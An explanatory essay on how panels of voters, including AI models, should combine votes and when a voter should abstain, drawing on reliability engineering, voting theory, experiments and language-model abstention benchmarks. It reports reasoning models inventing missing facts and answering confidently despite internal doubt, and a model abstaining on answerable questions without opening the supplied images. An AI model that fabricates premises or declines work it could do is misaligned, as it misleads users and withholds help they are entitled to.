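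A system that shuts down whenever any sensor reports danger can shut down needlessly. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain why engineers try to avoid this. Needless shutdowns interrupt production, stress equipment and make people lose confidence in the system, and restarting a plant has its own dangers. Sometimes the safety action is itself hazardous, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

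A common compromise is to use three sensors and shut the plant down when at least two report danger. To see why, assume each sensor independently misses a real danger 1% of the time and reports a false one 1% of the time.

| Rule for shutting down | Misses a real danger | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
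| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce missed dangers or false alarms only by roughly doubling the other. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both. Lundteigen and Rausand show that a system that needs k reports out of n still responds to a danger if n − k sensors miss it, and keeps running if k − 1 sensors report a false one. A two-out-of-three system can therefore tolerate one error of either kind.

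Engineers also have to consider how a failure affects the voting rule. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes three controllers whose outputs vote in the same way. If one gets stuck calling for a shutdown, either of the other two can stop the plant on its own. If it gets stuck on normal operation, the other two must agree to stop it. The system keeps working in both cases, but its quorum has changed. An AI panel has the same problem if one of its models starts giving the same answer to everything.

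The firm that owned shares before a possible crash is in a similar position to the plant, and should sell if the probability of a crash is above 25%. If a crash is as likely as not before the vote, two votes out of five are enough, because at competence 0.7 a crash that two models predict and three do not has a probability of 0.30. If only one such warning in ten precedes a crash, the firm needs four votes, because three leave the probability at 0.21. The quorum therefore falls as the harm from failing to act grows, but rises as the danger becomes rarer.

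### Collecting votes until one answer leads

A fixed panel wastes votes on easy questions and may have too few for hard ones. Instead, the group can ask for one vote at a time and stop as soon as an answer leads by k votes. If there are two possible answers, the winner is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^k), where p is the chance that a vote is right and q is the chance that it is wrong.

This is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester calculates the ratio of the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis to their probability under the other, and stops when the ratio is large or small enough. With independent voters of equal competence, the ratio is (p/q) raised to the power of the current lead, so stopping at a given ratio is the same as stopping at a given lead. No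 other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The average number of votes follows from the theory of gambling, where two players bet until one of them has lost all their money. If P is the probability that the right answer wins, it is

$$\frac{k(2P-1)}{2p-1}.$$

At competence 0.7 and k = 3, the winner is right with probability 0.927, and reaching a decision takes 6.4 votes on average. A fixed panel deciding by majority needs at least eleven votes to come close to that accuracy.

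The firm can still do nothing if it limits the number of votes. With at most nine votes and a required lead of three, it does nothing in 16% of cases and uses an average of 5.6 votes. When a wrong bet loses 3, the firm earns 0.597 per case, compared with 0.436 for a fixed panel of five with a quorum of four. It is wrong slightly more often than the panel when it acts (7.3% of the time compared with 5.5%), but it acts in 84% of cases, compared with 56% for the panel.

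If a firm holds a new vote every day until a trade passes, it ignores the earlier votes. Sequential voting counts every vote, and a vote against the leading answer reduces its lead.

Requiring a lead doesn't protect the group when voters are worse than chance on a question. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, voting until one answer leads by three still ends after about eight votes on average, and the wrong answer wins 77% of the time.

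### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of the moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

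The researchers made each move a separate question. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each question until one answer led by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

The formula explains why such a small lead was enough. If a single answer is wrong one time in a thousand and the errors are independent, a wrong answer gains a three-vote lead about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, compared with about 65% if the required lead were two. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes instead of three to keep the chance of error at about 0.1%.

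Before counting votes, the system discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words) or not in the required format, treating either as a sign of confusion, and asked again. In tests, the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once responses exceeded roughly 700 tokens. Long responses were too rare for the filter to change the overall error rate much, but it reduced the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong, the pattern most likely to make the group choose the wrong move. The filter didn't consider which move a response proposed. If it had discarded responses for disagreeing with the leading move, that move's lead would no longer have been evidence that it was correct.

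One move still needed 18 votes. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and made the same illegal move each time. The right answer eventually won, but the illegal move could have won if the misreading had been slightly more common.

The puzzle is also an easy case for voting. The prompt contained the full strategy, every move had one right answer, and the model almost always found it. A simpler rule that accepted the first answer to reach three votes would also have worked, so the experiment doesn't show that a three-vote lead was necessary. A firm that asks a model about a trade has no such strategy to give it. If the model misjudges the trade, asking it repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes will usually confirm the mistake.

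### Reliable panels often look divided

A cautious firm might do nothing whenever its models disagree, but this rule becomes less useful as the panel grows. Five voters with competence 0.9 are unanimous on 59% of questions, and twenty such voters on only 12%. With fourteen voters of competence 0.7, the majority is right on 94% of questions, although the panel is unanimous on only 0.7%.

Sasahara and colleagues compare how often a panel's majority is right with how often the panel visibly disagrees, meaning that each side gets at least two votes. Both become almost certain as the panel grows. If each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, each added voter multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq) and the chance of no visible disagreement by roughly p. The two factors are equal when p is 0.8.

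When voter competence is below 0.8, adding voters eventually makes visible disagreement more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with 14 voters at competence 0.7 and with six at 0.6. It never happens at 0.8 or above, though large panels still disagree most of the time. A firm that acts despite one dissenter but does nothing when there are two would therefore also stop acting on most questions as it added voters.

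Disagreement still matters because a close vote makes the majority less likely to be right. In the paper's example of 14 voters with competence 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone has seen the votes. An 8–6 result lowers this to 0.845, the probability for any two-vote lead at that competence. The firm should compare its threshold with 0.845.

The figure of 0.845 depends on every question being equally hard. Sasahara and colleagues also consider a mixture in which competence is 0.89 on half of the questions and 0.51 on the other half, which keeps the average at 0.7. An 8–6 vote then almost always comes from the hard half, and the leading answer is right with probability only about 0.52. Even a firm with a threshold of 0.75 should then do nothing. A firm that keeps a record of its votes can check which case applies by counting how often its past 8–6 decisions were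 right.

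## When should a single voter say "don't know"?

A voter should abstain when its vote would make the group more likely to get the answer wrong. This depends on the other voters and the voting rule as well as the voter's own competence. An earlier example showed that a strong voter can do better alone than in a majority vote with two weaker ones.

Suppose three independent voters decide by majority, one with competence 0.9 and two with competence 0.55. The majority is right if the strong voter is right and at least one weak voter agrees, or if the strong voter is wrong and both weak voters are right. The probability of this is

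$$0.9\,(1-0.45^2)+0.1\times 0.55^2=0.748.$$

If the weak voters abstain, the strong voter decides alone and is right with probability 0.9. But in a group with competences 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.826. This is higher than the strongest voter's 0.8, so all three should vote.

In the first group, abstaining helps only if both weak voters do it. If only one abstains, the other can tie with the strong voter. With ties settled by a coin toss, the group is right with probability 0.725, which is lower than if all three had voted.

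### Weighting votes by competence

The two groups differ in whether the weaker voters, when they agree with each other, are better evidence than the strongest voter. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a rule that makes this comparison automatically. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that it is the best possible rule when voters are independent, their competences are known and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A voter with competence p gets the weight

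$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the logarithm of the odds that it is right. The group adds up the weights of the yes voters, subtracts those of the no voters, and answers yes if the result is positive.

| Competence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |

In the first group, the weak voters have a combined weight of 0.40, so they can never overrule the strong voter, whose weight is 2.20. Overruling that voter would take a lead of eleven weak votes. In the second group, the two voters with competence 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69 against the other voter's 1.39, so they should win when they agree. In this group, the weighted vote gives the same result as a simple majority.

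The rule is optimal because the weighted total is the log odds that yes is right, so the group picks the more probable answer for every pattern of votes. If all voters are equally competent, the total depends only on the margin, as in the earlier formula for what a lead is worth.

When the weights are known, weak voters don't need to abstain. Ignoring a voter means giving it a weight of zero, and the best rule would already do that if it improved the result. The rule gives zero weight only to a voter that is right exactly half the time. A voter with competence 0.35 gets a negative weight, so its yes counts as a weak vote for no.

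Weak votes can also affect whether the group should act at all. Suppose the strong voter in the first group says yes to a trade. The trade is good with probability 0.93 if both weak voters agree and 0.86 if both disagree. A firm with a payoff threshold of 0.88 should make the trade in the first case and do nothing in the second. If the weak voters had abstained, the firm would have known only the strong voter's 0.9 and made the trade in both cases.

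The firm has to estimate competence from a limited number of test questions. A model with competence 0.9 gets 20 out of 20 right about 12% of the time, and the formula would then give it infinite weight, so its vote would override any number of others. Berend and Kontorovich examine several remedies. One replaces the logarithm with the estimated competence minus one half, which works with very little data but makes poor use of a single excellent voter. Another starts from a prior belief about competence. If every competence level is equally likely beforehand, this amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to each voter's record, so a perfect score on 20 questions gives a weight of 3.0.

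To guarantee with 95% probability that the estimated weights of three voters are all within 0.5 of their true values, the paper's general result requires about 4,900 questions for a voter with competence 0.9. This is a worst-case figure, and a rough calculation suggests that a few hundred would usually be enough. But a firm that trades once a week would take years to collect even that many results. Until then, letting weak voters abstain is a simpler alternative.

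### The swing voter's curse

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why a poorly informed voter may do better to abstain, even when voting is free and the voter has an opinion. A vote can change the result only when the other votes are tied or one vote apart. The voter should therefore consider what it could infer if the others had split that closely.

In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative. The alternative is better if it is cheap, but there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the true cost, and nobody knows how many do. All voters want the same thing, the majority of votes cast decides, and a coin toss settles ties.

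Uninformed voters can be wrong to support the status quo even though it is probably better. If they all support it, one more uninformed vote can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative, and only voters who know that the alternative is better would do that. So whenever the extra vote changes the result, it defeats the better choice.

Switching to the alternative doesn't solve the problem. If all the uninformed voters switched, the only votes for the status quo would come from voters who knew it was better, and an uninformed vote would again affect the result only when it was wrong.

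If the uninformed voters abstain, the informed ones decide. If one uninformed voter votes anyway, that vote can change the result only when there is exactly one informed voter and the two disagree, which leaves the result to a coin toss. This can only do harm, so an uninformed voter should abstain, even when 90% sure that the status quo is better.

The argument is less clear-cut when nobody is certain. In the group with competences 0.9, 0.55 and 0.55, if one weak voter abstains, the other can affect the result only by disagreeing with the strong voter. The strong voter is right in 88% of such disagreements, so the other weak voter should abstain too. But if the first weak voter votes, the second should vote as well, because the group is then right with probability 0.748 rather than 0.725. The group can therefore get stuck with everyone voting, since no single voter can improve the result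 by abstaining. A firm that runs its own models can avoid this by telling both weak ones to abstain.

The argument also depends on which voters are present. Suppose a panel contains two voters that always vote yes. If the uninformed voters all abstain, these two can outvote a single informed voter who votes no. Some uninformed voters should then vote no to cancel them out. In an AI panel, removing the two faulty models would be simpler, but the firm has to notice them first.

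### Experiments with human voters

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested these predictions on 56 Princeton students. In each of 30 rounds, groups of seven had to identify which of two jars a die roll had selected. One jar contained six white balls and two red ones, the other six white balls and two yellow ones. Each student saw one ball from the selected jar. A red or yellow ball revealed the jar and a white one gave no information, so on average a quarter of the students knew which jar it was. They could all vote for either jar or abstain, and every member of the group earned 80 cents if the majority of votes cast was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

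In some rounds, a computer added two or four votes for the first jar, regardless of the truth. When both jars are equally likely, the theory predicts that uninformed students will all abstain if there are no computer votes, and will vote for the second jar more often as the number of computer votes rises.

| Computer votes for the first jar | Predicted share voting for the second jar | Actual share voting for the second jar | Actual share abstaining |
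|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% | 19% |

The students had no information about the jar in any of these cases, so the computer votes must have caused the large change in their behaviour. All 422 informed votes were for the right jar.

The students followed the theory less closely when the first jar was slightly more likely, with a probability of 5/9. Without computer votes, they should still all have abstained, but 20% voted for the likelier jar and 7% for the other. Even a few such votes made groups wrong more often. When exactly one member of a group was informed and there were no computer votes, the group should always have been right. It was right in 87.5% of cases when the jars were equally likely and in 75% when one was slightly more likely.

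Informed voters in this experiment were never wrong, so deferring to them was easy to justify. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who are only somewhat more likely to be right than other voters. It also compares abstaining with delegating, where a voter gives its vote to an expert to cast along with the expert's own.

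The first experiment had 150 participants, in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. Experts received a hint that was right 70% of the time. Each of the other participants received a hint that was right between 50% and 70% of the time, and knew its exact accuracy. In theory, both options could slightly improve on a vote in which everyone takes part, if people use them sparingly.

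| | Groups of five | Groups of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 0.717 | 0.832 |
| Best use of delegation | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Best use of abstention | 0.724 | 0.849 |
| Delegate if own hint is right less often than | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Abstain if own hint is right less often than | 58% | 58% |

A participant whose hint is right 60% of the time should vote, even knowing that an expert is right 70% of the time. Suppose a group has one expert and two non-experts, and the second non-expert votes. The first non-expert's choice matters only when the other two disagree and its own hint matches the second non-expert's. Two independent hints then point against the expert's one, and together they are slightly more likely to be right. Considering what a close vote implies can therefore give a swing voter a reason to vote as well as a reason to abstain.

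Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have, but abstained about as often as the theory predicts. Campbell and colleagues simulated the experiment 100,000 times from the recorded choices and looked at decisions where delegation or abstention gave a different result from universal voting. Universal voting did better than delegation in 85% of the simulations with groups of five and 67% with groups of fifteen. It did better than abstention in only 48% and 26%. Abstention might have done better still if participants hadn't cast about 10% of their votes against their own hints.

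The second experiment replaced the numerical hints with a visual task. The 550 online participants saw 300 moving dots for one second and had to say whether a small fraction of them was drifting left or right. They could then vote or delegate in one version, and vote or abstain in the other. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent scores. About half of the participants delegated, while between a quarter and a third abstained. In groups of 5, 15 and 125, universal voting was right most often, with abstention slightly behind and delegation last.

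Abstention depends on voters knowing when they are weak, and in this task they mostly didn't. Participants estimated their average accuracy well (58% against an actual 59% in the groups of 5 and 15), but accuracy hardly predicted who chose to vote. They also thought the experts were right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%. Both errors matter for AI panels, though language models may not share people's habits. A rule that makes the wrong voters abstain only shrinks the group, and one that passes votes to an overrated expert makes the group depend on fewer independent opinions.

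### Voters that learn their own reliability

In Karge's scheme, voters use their results on practice questions to decide whether to take part in the final vote. Each voter represents its belief about its own competence with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Both parameters start at 1, which treats all competences as equally likely. Each right answer adds 1 to α and each wrong answer adds 1 to β, so after k right answers out of n, α is 1 + k and β is 1 + n − k. The curve narrows as the record gets longer, so 20 right and 30 wrong answers are much stronger evidence of weakness than 2 right and 3 wrong.

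The voter's confidence is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the right of one half. The voter votes if this share exceeds a fixed gate and abstains otherwise. With α = 4 and β = 3, for example, its confidence is about 0.65, so it votes if the gate is 0.5 and abstains if the gate is 0.75.

An important limitation of the model is that the voter judges its average competence on a type of question, not its chance of being right on the question at hand. A voter that passes the gate therefore votes even when it is guessing, and one that fails abstains even on questions it could answer easily. The informed voters in the swing voter's curse, by contrast, know something about the particular decision.

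### How strict should the gate be?

Karge simulated the scheme with half of the voters at competence 0.35 and half at 0.75, for an average of 0.55. Each run had 20 rounds, the last of which was the real vote, and Karge ran each setting 2,000 times. Groups that used the gate were right more often than groups in which everyone voted, except when the gate was so strict that even the stronger voters often failed to pass it.

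The size of these effects follows from the binomial distribution. The table assumes 50 voters and, like Karge, counts a tie as a failure.

| Requirement on 19 practice questions | Strong voters who vote | Weak voters who vote | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| At least 10 right (gate of 0.5) | 99% | 9% | 99% |
| At least 14 right (gate of 0.95) | 67% | 0.1% | 98% |
| At least 17 right (gate of 0.999) | 11% | almost none | 70% |

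A gate of 0.5 removes most of the weak voters and almost none of the strong ones. Raising it to 0.95 excludes a third of the strong voters with little further benefit. With a gate of 0.999, fewer than three voters remain on average, and the group does slightly worse than if everyone had voted. Many of the group's failures are ties or cases where nobody votes, so a firm that does nothing then would miss opportunities more often than it made bad trades.

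The gate also works if voters start with the wrong idea of their abilities. Karge tested this by making strong voters pessimistic and weak ones optimistic. When these initial beliefs counted as much as eight practice questions, a gate of 0.5 still admitted 92% of the strong voters and 19% of the weak ones.

The gate can't help when all the voters are equally competent. If everyone has competence 0.55, about a third abstain because, through bad luck, they fail to get ten out of nineteen right. The remaining voters are no better than those who abstained, and the group is smaller.

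### Karge's guarantees

Let v be the probability that a voter passes the gate, and T the total number of rounds. The expected lead of the right answer over the wrong one is then

$$S=\sum_i (2p_i-1)\,v_i,$$

because a voter who takes part contributes +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p. Karge proves that the group is right with probability at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{S^2}{2\sum_i\left[(T-1)(2p_i-1)^2+4\right]}\right).$$

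The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a total can stray from its expected value when each new piece of information can shift the forecast only by a limited amount. A practice result can shift the forecast for a voter's final vote by at most |2p − 1|, and the final vote can shift it by at most 2. The denominator is the sum of the squares of these limits. The argument requires the expected lead S to be positive. Because the formula squares S, it would also give a reassuring number for a group whose majority is usually wrong.

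Karge calls it a collective hallucination when the group accepts a false claim. Voters in the model are equally competent on true and false claims, so by the same calculation, the probability of this is at most the exponential term in the formula.

For realistic numbers of voters, these guarantees are very weak. In the example with 50 voters and a gate of 0.5, S is 11.7 and the group is right about 99% of the time, but the theorem guarantees a success rate of only 17% and limits the chance of a collective hallucination to 83%. Guaranteeing a success rate of 95% would take almost 800 voters.

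More practice makes the guarantee weaker still, because every practice round adds to the denominator. With 100 practice questions instead of 19, the gate separates strong and weak voters almost perfectly, yet the guaranteed success rate falls from 17% to 7%. This is a defect of the proof, not of the scheme. Under Karge's own assumptions, the voters' final votes are independent of one another, so the simpler Hoeffding inequality applies to them directly and gives

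$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{S^2}{2N}\right)$$

for N voters. This guarantees 75% after 19 practice questions and 79% after 100.

Karge also shows that the probability of a right decision approaches 1 as the group grows, under two conditions. Average competence must stay above one half by some fixed amount, and every voter with competence of at least one half must have some minimum chance of passing the gate. The proof also requires all voters to face the same gate. Suppose instead that the strong voters in the example must get 17 out of 19 right while the weak ones always vote. Average competence is still 0.55, and the strong voters still pass 11% of the time. But most votes now come from the weak voters, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

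The assumptions about feedback are also hard to meet. After every practice question, a voter has to learn whether its answer was correct, and the final question has to be of the same kind. For a firm whose trades last three months, 19 practice rounds one after another would take almost five years. By then the market would have changed, and the developer would probably have replaced the model. The firm can test models on past trades instead, but the models' training data may include the outcomes, which would inflate their scores.

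The theorem also requires errors to be independent between voters and between rounds. If five models share a misconception and the practice questions don't reveal it, all five pass the gate and make the same mistake in the final vote. Karge leaves shared errors, and tests with real language models, to future work.

### Abstaining to save costs

The voters discussed so far abstain because they are in doubt, but voters may also abstain because voting takes time or money. Abstaining out of doubt, if the doubt is accurate, removes mainly weak votes, while abstaining to save time or money can remove strong ones just as easily. If six of eleven voters with competence 0.7 drop out at random, the probability that the majority is right falls from 0.922 to 0.837.

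*On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) studies elections in which people vote only if their chance of deciding the result seems high enough to justify the effort. If everyone in a large electorate voted, the better option would almost certainly win, because each person is more likely to prefer it. But if people believe that a single vote hardly matters in a large electorate, only those who can vote without effort take part. The option that more of them prefer then wins, even if most people prefer the other.

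If people still think their vote matters when the race is close, the better option's supporters see less reason to vote as it pulls ahead, and its lead shrinks again. The result can be a large turnout and a near tie. Whether the better option still wins depends on how quickly its percentage lead shrinks as the electorate grows. Random variation in the percentages shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters. The better option's chance of winning approaches 1 if its lead shrinks more slowly than this, and 1/2 if its lead shrinks faster.

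Between these two cases, the chance settles at some value below 1. In one of the paper's examples, 60% of the population prefers the better option, but even when that option leads, its chance of winning levels off at about 95%. Adding more people doesn't raise that chance, because those whose votes would have secured the lead don't vote.

An operator may decide whether a vote is worth the computing time, though AI models usually don't decide this themselves. If the operator limits how long each model can run and records every timeout as "don't know", the missing votes may not be random. Suppose finding a flaw in a proposed trade takes longer than finding an argument for it. Models that would have voted no then time out more often, so the remaining votes are skewed towards yes. The operator should therefore record timeouts separately from "don't know" answers.

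### How to count a "don't know"

A voting rule can ignore abstentions (as a majority of votes cast does), count them against acting (as a quorum does), or treat them as evidence. The table compares the first two, with a quorum of three out of five, and shows the probability that yes is right. It assumes a competence of 0.7, equal numbers of good and bad trades, and abstentions that carry no information.

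| Votes | Majority of votes cast | Quorum of three | Probability that yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 3 abstentions | Trade | Do nothing | 0.845 |
| 1 yes, 4 abstentions | Trade | Do nothing | 0.70 |
| 3 yes, 2 no | Trade | Trade | 0.70 |
| 2 yes, 3 no | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0.30 |

With a payoff threshold of 0.75, only the first of these trades is worth making. The majority rule accepts it but also accepts two bad trades, because it requires a lead of only one vote. The quorum rule rejects the good trade and accepts the one with a 3–2 vote, because it counts only yes votes. Requiring a margin of two votes gives the right decision in all four cases.

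However, abstentions often carry information. Suppose models abstain on 20% of good trades and 40% of bad ones, and the votes they cast are right 70% of the time. Each abstention then halves the odds that a trade is good, and a trade with two yes votes and three abstentions has only a 0.55 probability of being good.

Abstentions can matter even if they are equally common for good and bad trades, because they may indicate that a trade is hard to judge. Suppose half of all trades are easy, with competence 0.9 and a 10% abstention rate, and half are hard, with competence 0.55 and a 60% abstention rate. Across all trades, 79% of the votes cast are right. If two of five voters vote yes and the other three abstain, a firm that ignored the abstentions and used this average would conclude that the trade is good with probability 0.94. The true probability is 0.61, because a trade with three abstentions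 out of five is almost always a hard one.

In other cases, it is right to ignore abstentions. If three of the five models never vote on biotechnology shares because they know little about them, their abstentions are not evidence about any particular biotechnology trade. If the other two are specialists with competence 0.9 and independent errors, they are right with probability 0.988 when they agree. A quorum of three would still block every such trade.

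The firm can find out which case it is in by recording how often trades with each pattern of votes and abstentions turned out well. It should do this before telling weak models to abstain, because that advice assumes that the voting rule ignores abstentions. In the group with competences 0.9, 0.55 and 0.55, if the two weaker models abstain, the probability of a right answer rises from 0.748 to 0.9 when the majority of votes cast decides. If the firm instead requires two yes votes out of three, it never trades when those models abstain, because the strong model has only one vote.

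## Do language models know when they should not answer?

Abstaining helps the group only if a voter does it more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when it must answer them all, and is then allowed to abstain on 20. If it picks the 20 at random, it gives up 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones on average, and its accuracy on the rest stays at about 70%. If it would have got 15 of the 20 wrong, its accuracy on the rest rises to 81%. The last two columns of the table show the effect on a majority vote of five such voters with independent errors.

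| Voter | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Accuracy when it answers | Group right | Group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 84% | 16% |
| Abstains at random | 56 | 24 | 20 | 70% | 73% | 14% |
| Abstains mostly when wrong | 65 | 15 | 20 | 81% | 88% | 5% |

In the remaining cases, the vote ends in a tie. Random abstention mainly shrinks the panel, while informative abstention at the same rate removes more than two thirds of the group's errors.

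A firm can test whether a model's abstentions are informative by asking it the same questions twice, once with permission to abstain and once without. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses two such prompts, only one of which tells the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The abstentions are informative if the answers they replace are wrong more often than the model's answers in general. In the last row of the table, 75% of the replaced answers are wrong, compared with 30% of the model's answers in general.

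In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma almost never abstained and was wrong on 58.7%. Llama therefore seems to have abstained mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

Some questions call for abstention however much a model knows. Nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5 mg per kilogram" without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, ask about things that have changed since the model's training, are matters of opinion, leave out a necessary fact, or don't make clear what the user wants.

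The researchers tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. A small language model classified the responses as abstaining or not, and matched human judgements 88% of the time. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

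Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts. The models often invented the missing facts. Their reasoning expressed more doubt, but their final answers were still definite. If a firm forgets to include the purchase price in its prompt, a model might therefore vote based on a price it invented.

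Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training rewards that favour definite answers. In a separate series of models, abstention got worse during the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in six model families, a broader basis for a general claim than two pairs of models. All the reasoning models tested were also less reliable than human participants at recognising unanswerable questions. At most about a quarter of the reasoning was needed to detect that information was missing, but the models carried on anyway. These were open models with at most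 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Models released in 2026

Leading models have become much better at withholding wrong answers to factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no internet access, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, is a harder edition without the questions that had become too easy. The table is calculated from the published scores, and its last column is the selective risk.

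| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable gets more questions right than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, Carbon scores higher, 54 to 46. The best score in the 2025 test was 4.8.

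The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Fable's rate is about 69%, although only 24% of its answers are wrong. A model can also get a low rate by hardly ever answering. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

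A newer model can abstain less than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, and the two models know about the same facts, at least half of the extra answers were wrong.

Noticing that none of the available answers is right is a different problem. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with the option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with a false one and asked again. The first three columns of figures below are for the original questions, and the shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

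| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained without the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 20% | 36% | 47% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |

A voter that doesn't know the answer should abstain, but Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on an original question as a mistake because the right answer was among the options. If Astra knows as much as Sol, then for every 100 questions, it withheld about 24 right answers and 39 wrong ones. Its abstentions would then be informative, but they would also discard many right answers. If Astra knows more than Sol, it withheld even more right answers.

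Without the right option, every model should have abstained every time, yet abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra chose a false option on about 26% of questions, compared with 3% before. The models seem to abstain when a subject is hard, and much less when the choices are bad. So if a firm asks its panel whether to buy a share or bet against it, it may get a clear vote even when neither trade would make money. (Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answers may be wrong.)

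Models that can look things up may also abstain before they have looked. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well models use satellite images to answer questions about changes on the ground. On 12 questions with too little evidence, asked three times each, GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 runs. But it also abstained in 39% of runs on answerable questions about what the images show, and in 95% of those abstentions it hadn't opened any images. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of the 36 runs with too little evidence and in only 4% of runs on the answerable image questions, so a model can abstain when it should without often abstaining needlessly. A firm should check that a model has read the documents about a trade before treating its "don't know" as a sign of doubt.

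### Measuring a model's confidence

When a model decides for itself whether to abstain, it also sets how confident it must be to answer. For the operator to set that threshold instead, they need a numerical measure of the model's confidence. The operator can ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question and count how often the answers agree, or read the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer.

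Calibration is the match between such a number and the actual frequency of being right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The second group is right exactly as often as the model stated, but the first is right only 75% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

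$$0.6\times|0.75-0.90|+0.4\times|0.60-0.60|=0.09.$$

A firm with a record like this can correct the error by reading "90%" as 75%. But if a model states 70% confidence for every question, the firm can't use that number to tell good answers from bad ones, even if 70% of the answers are right and the calibration error is zero.

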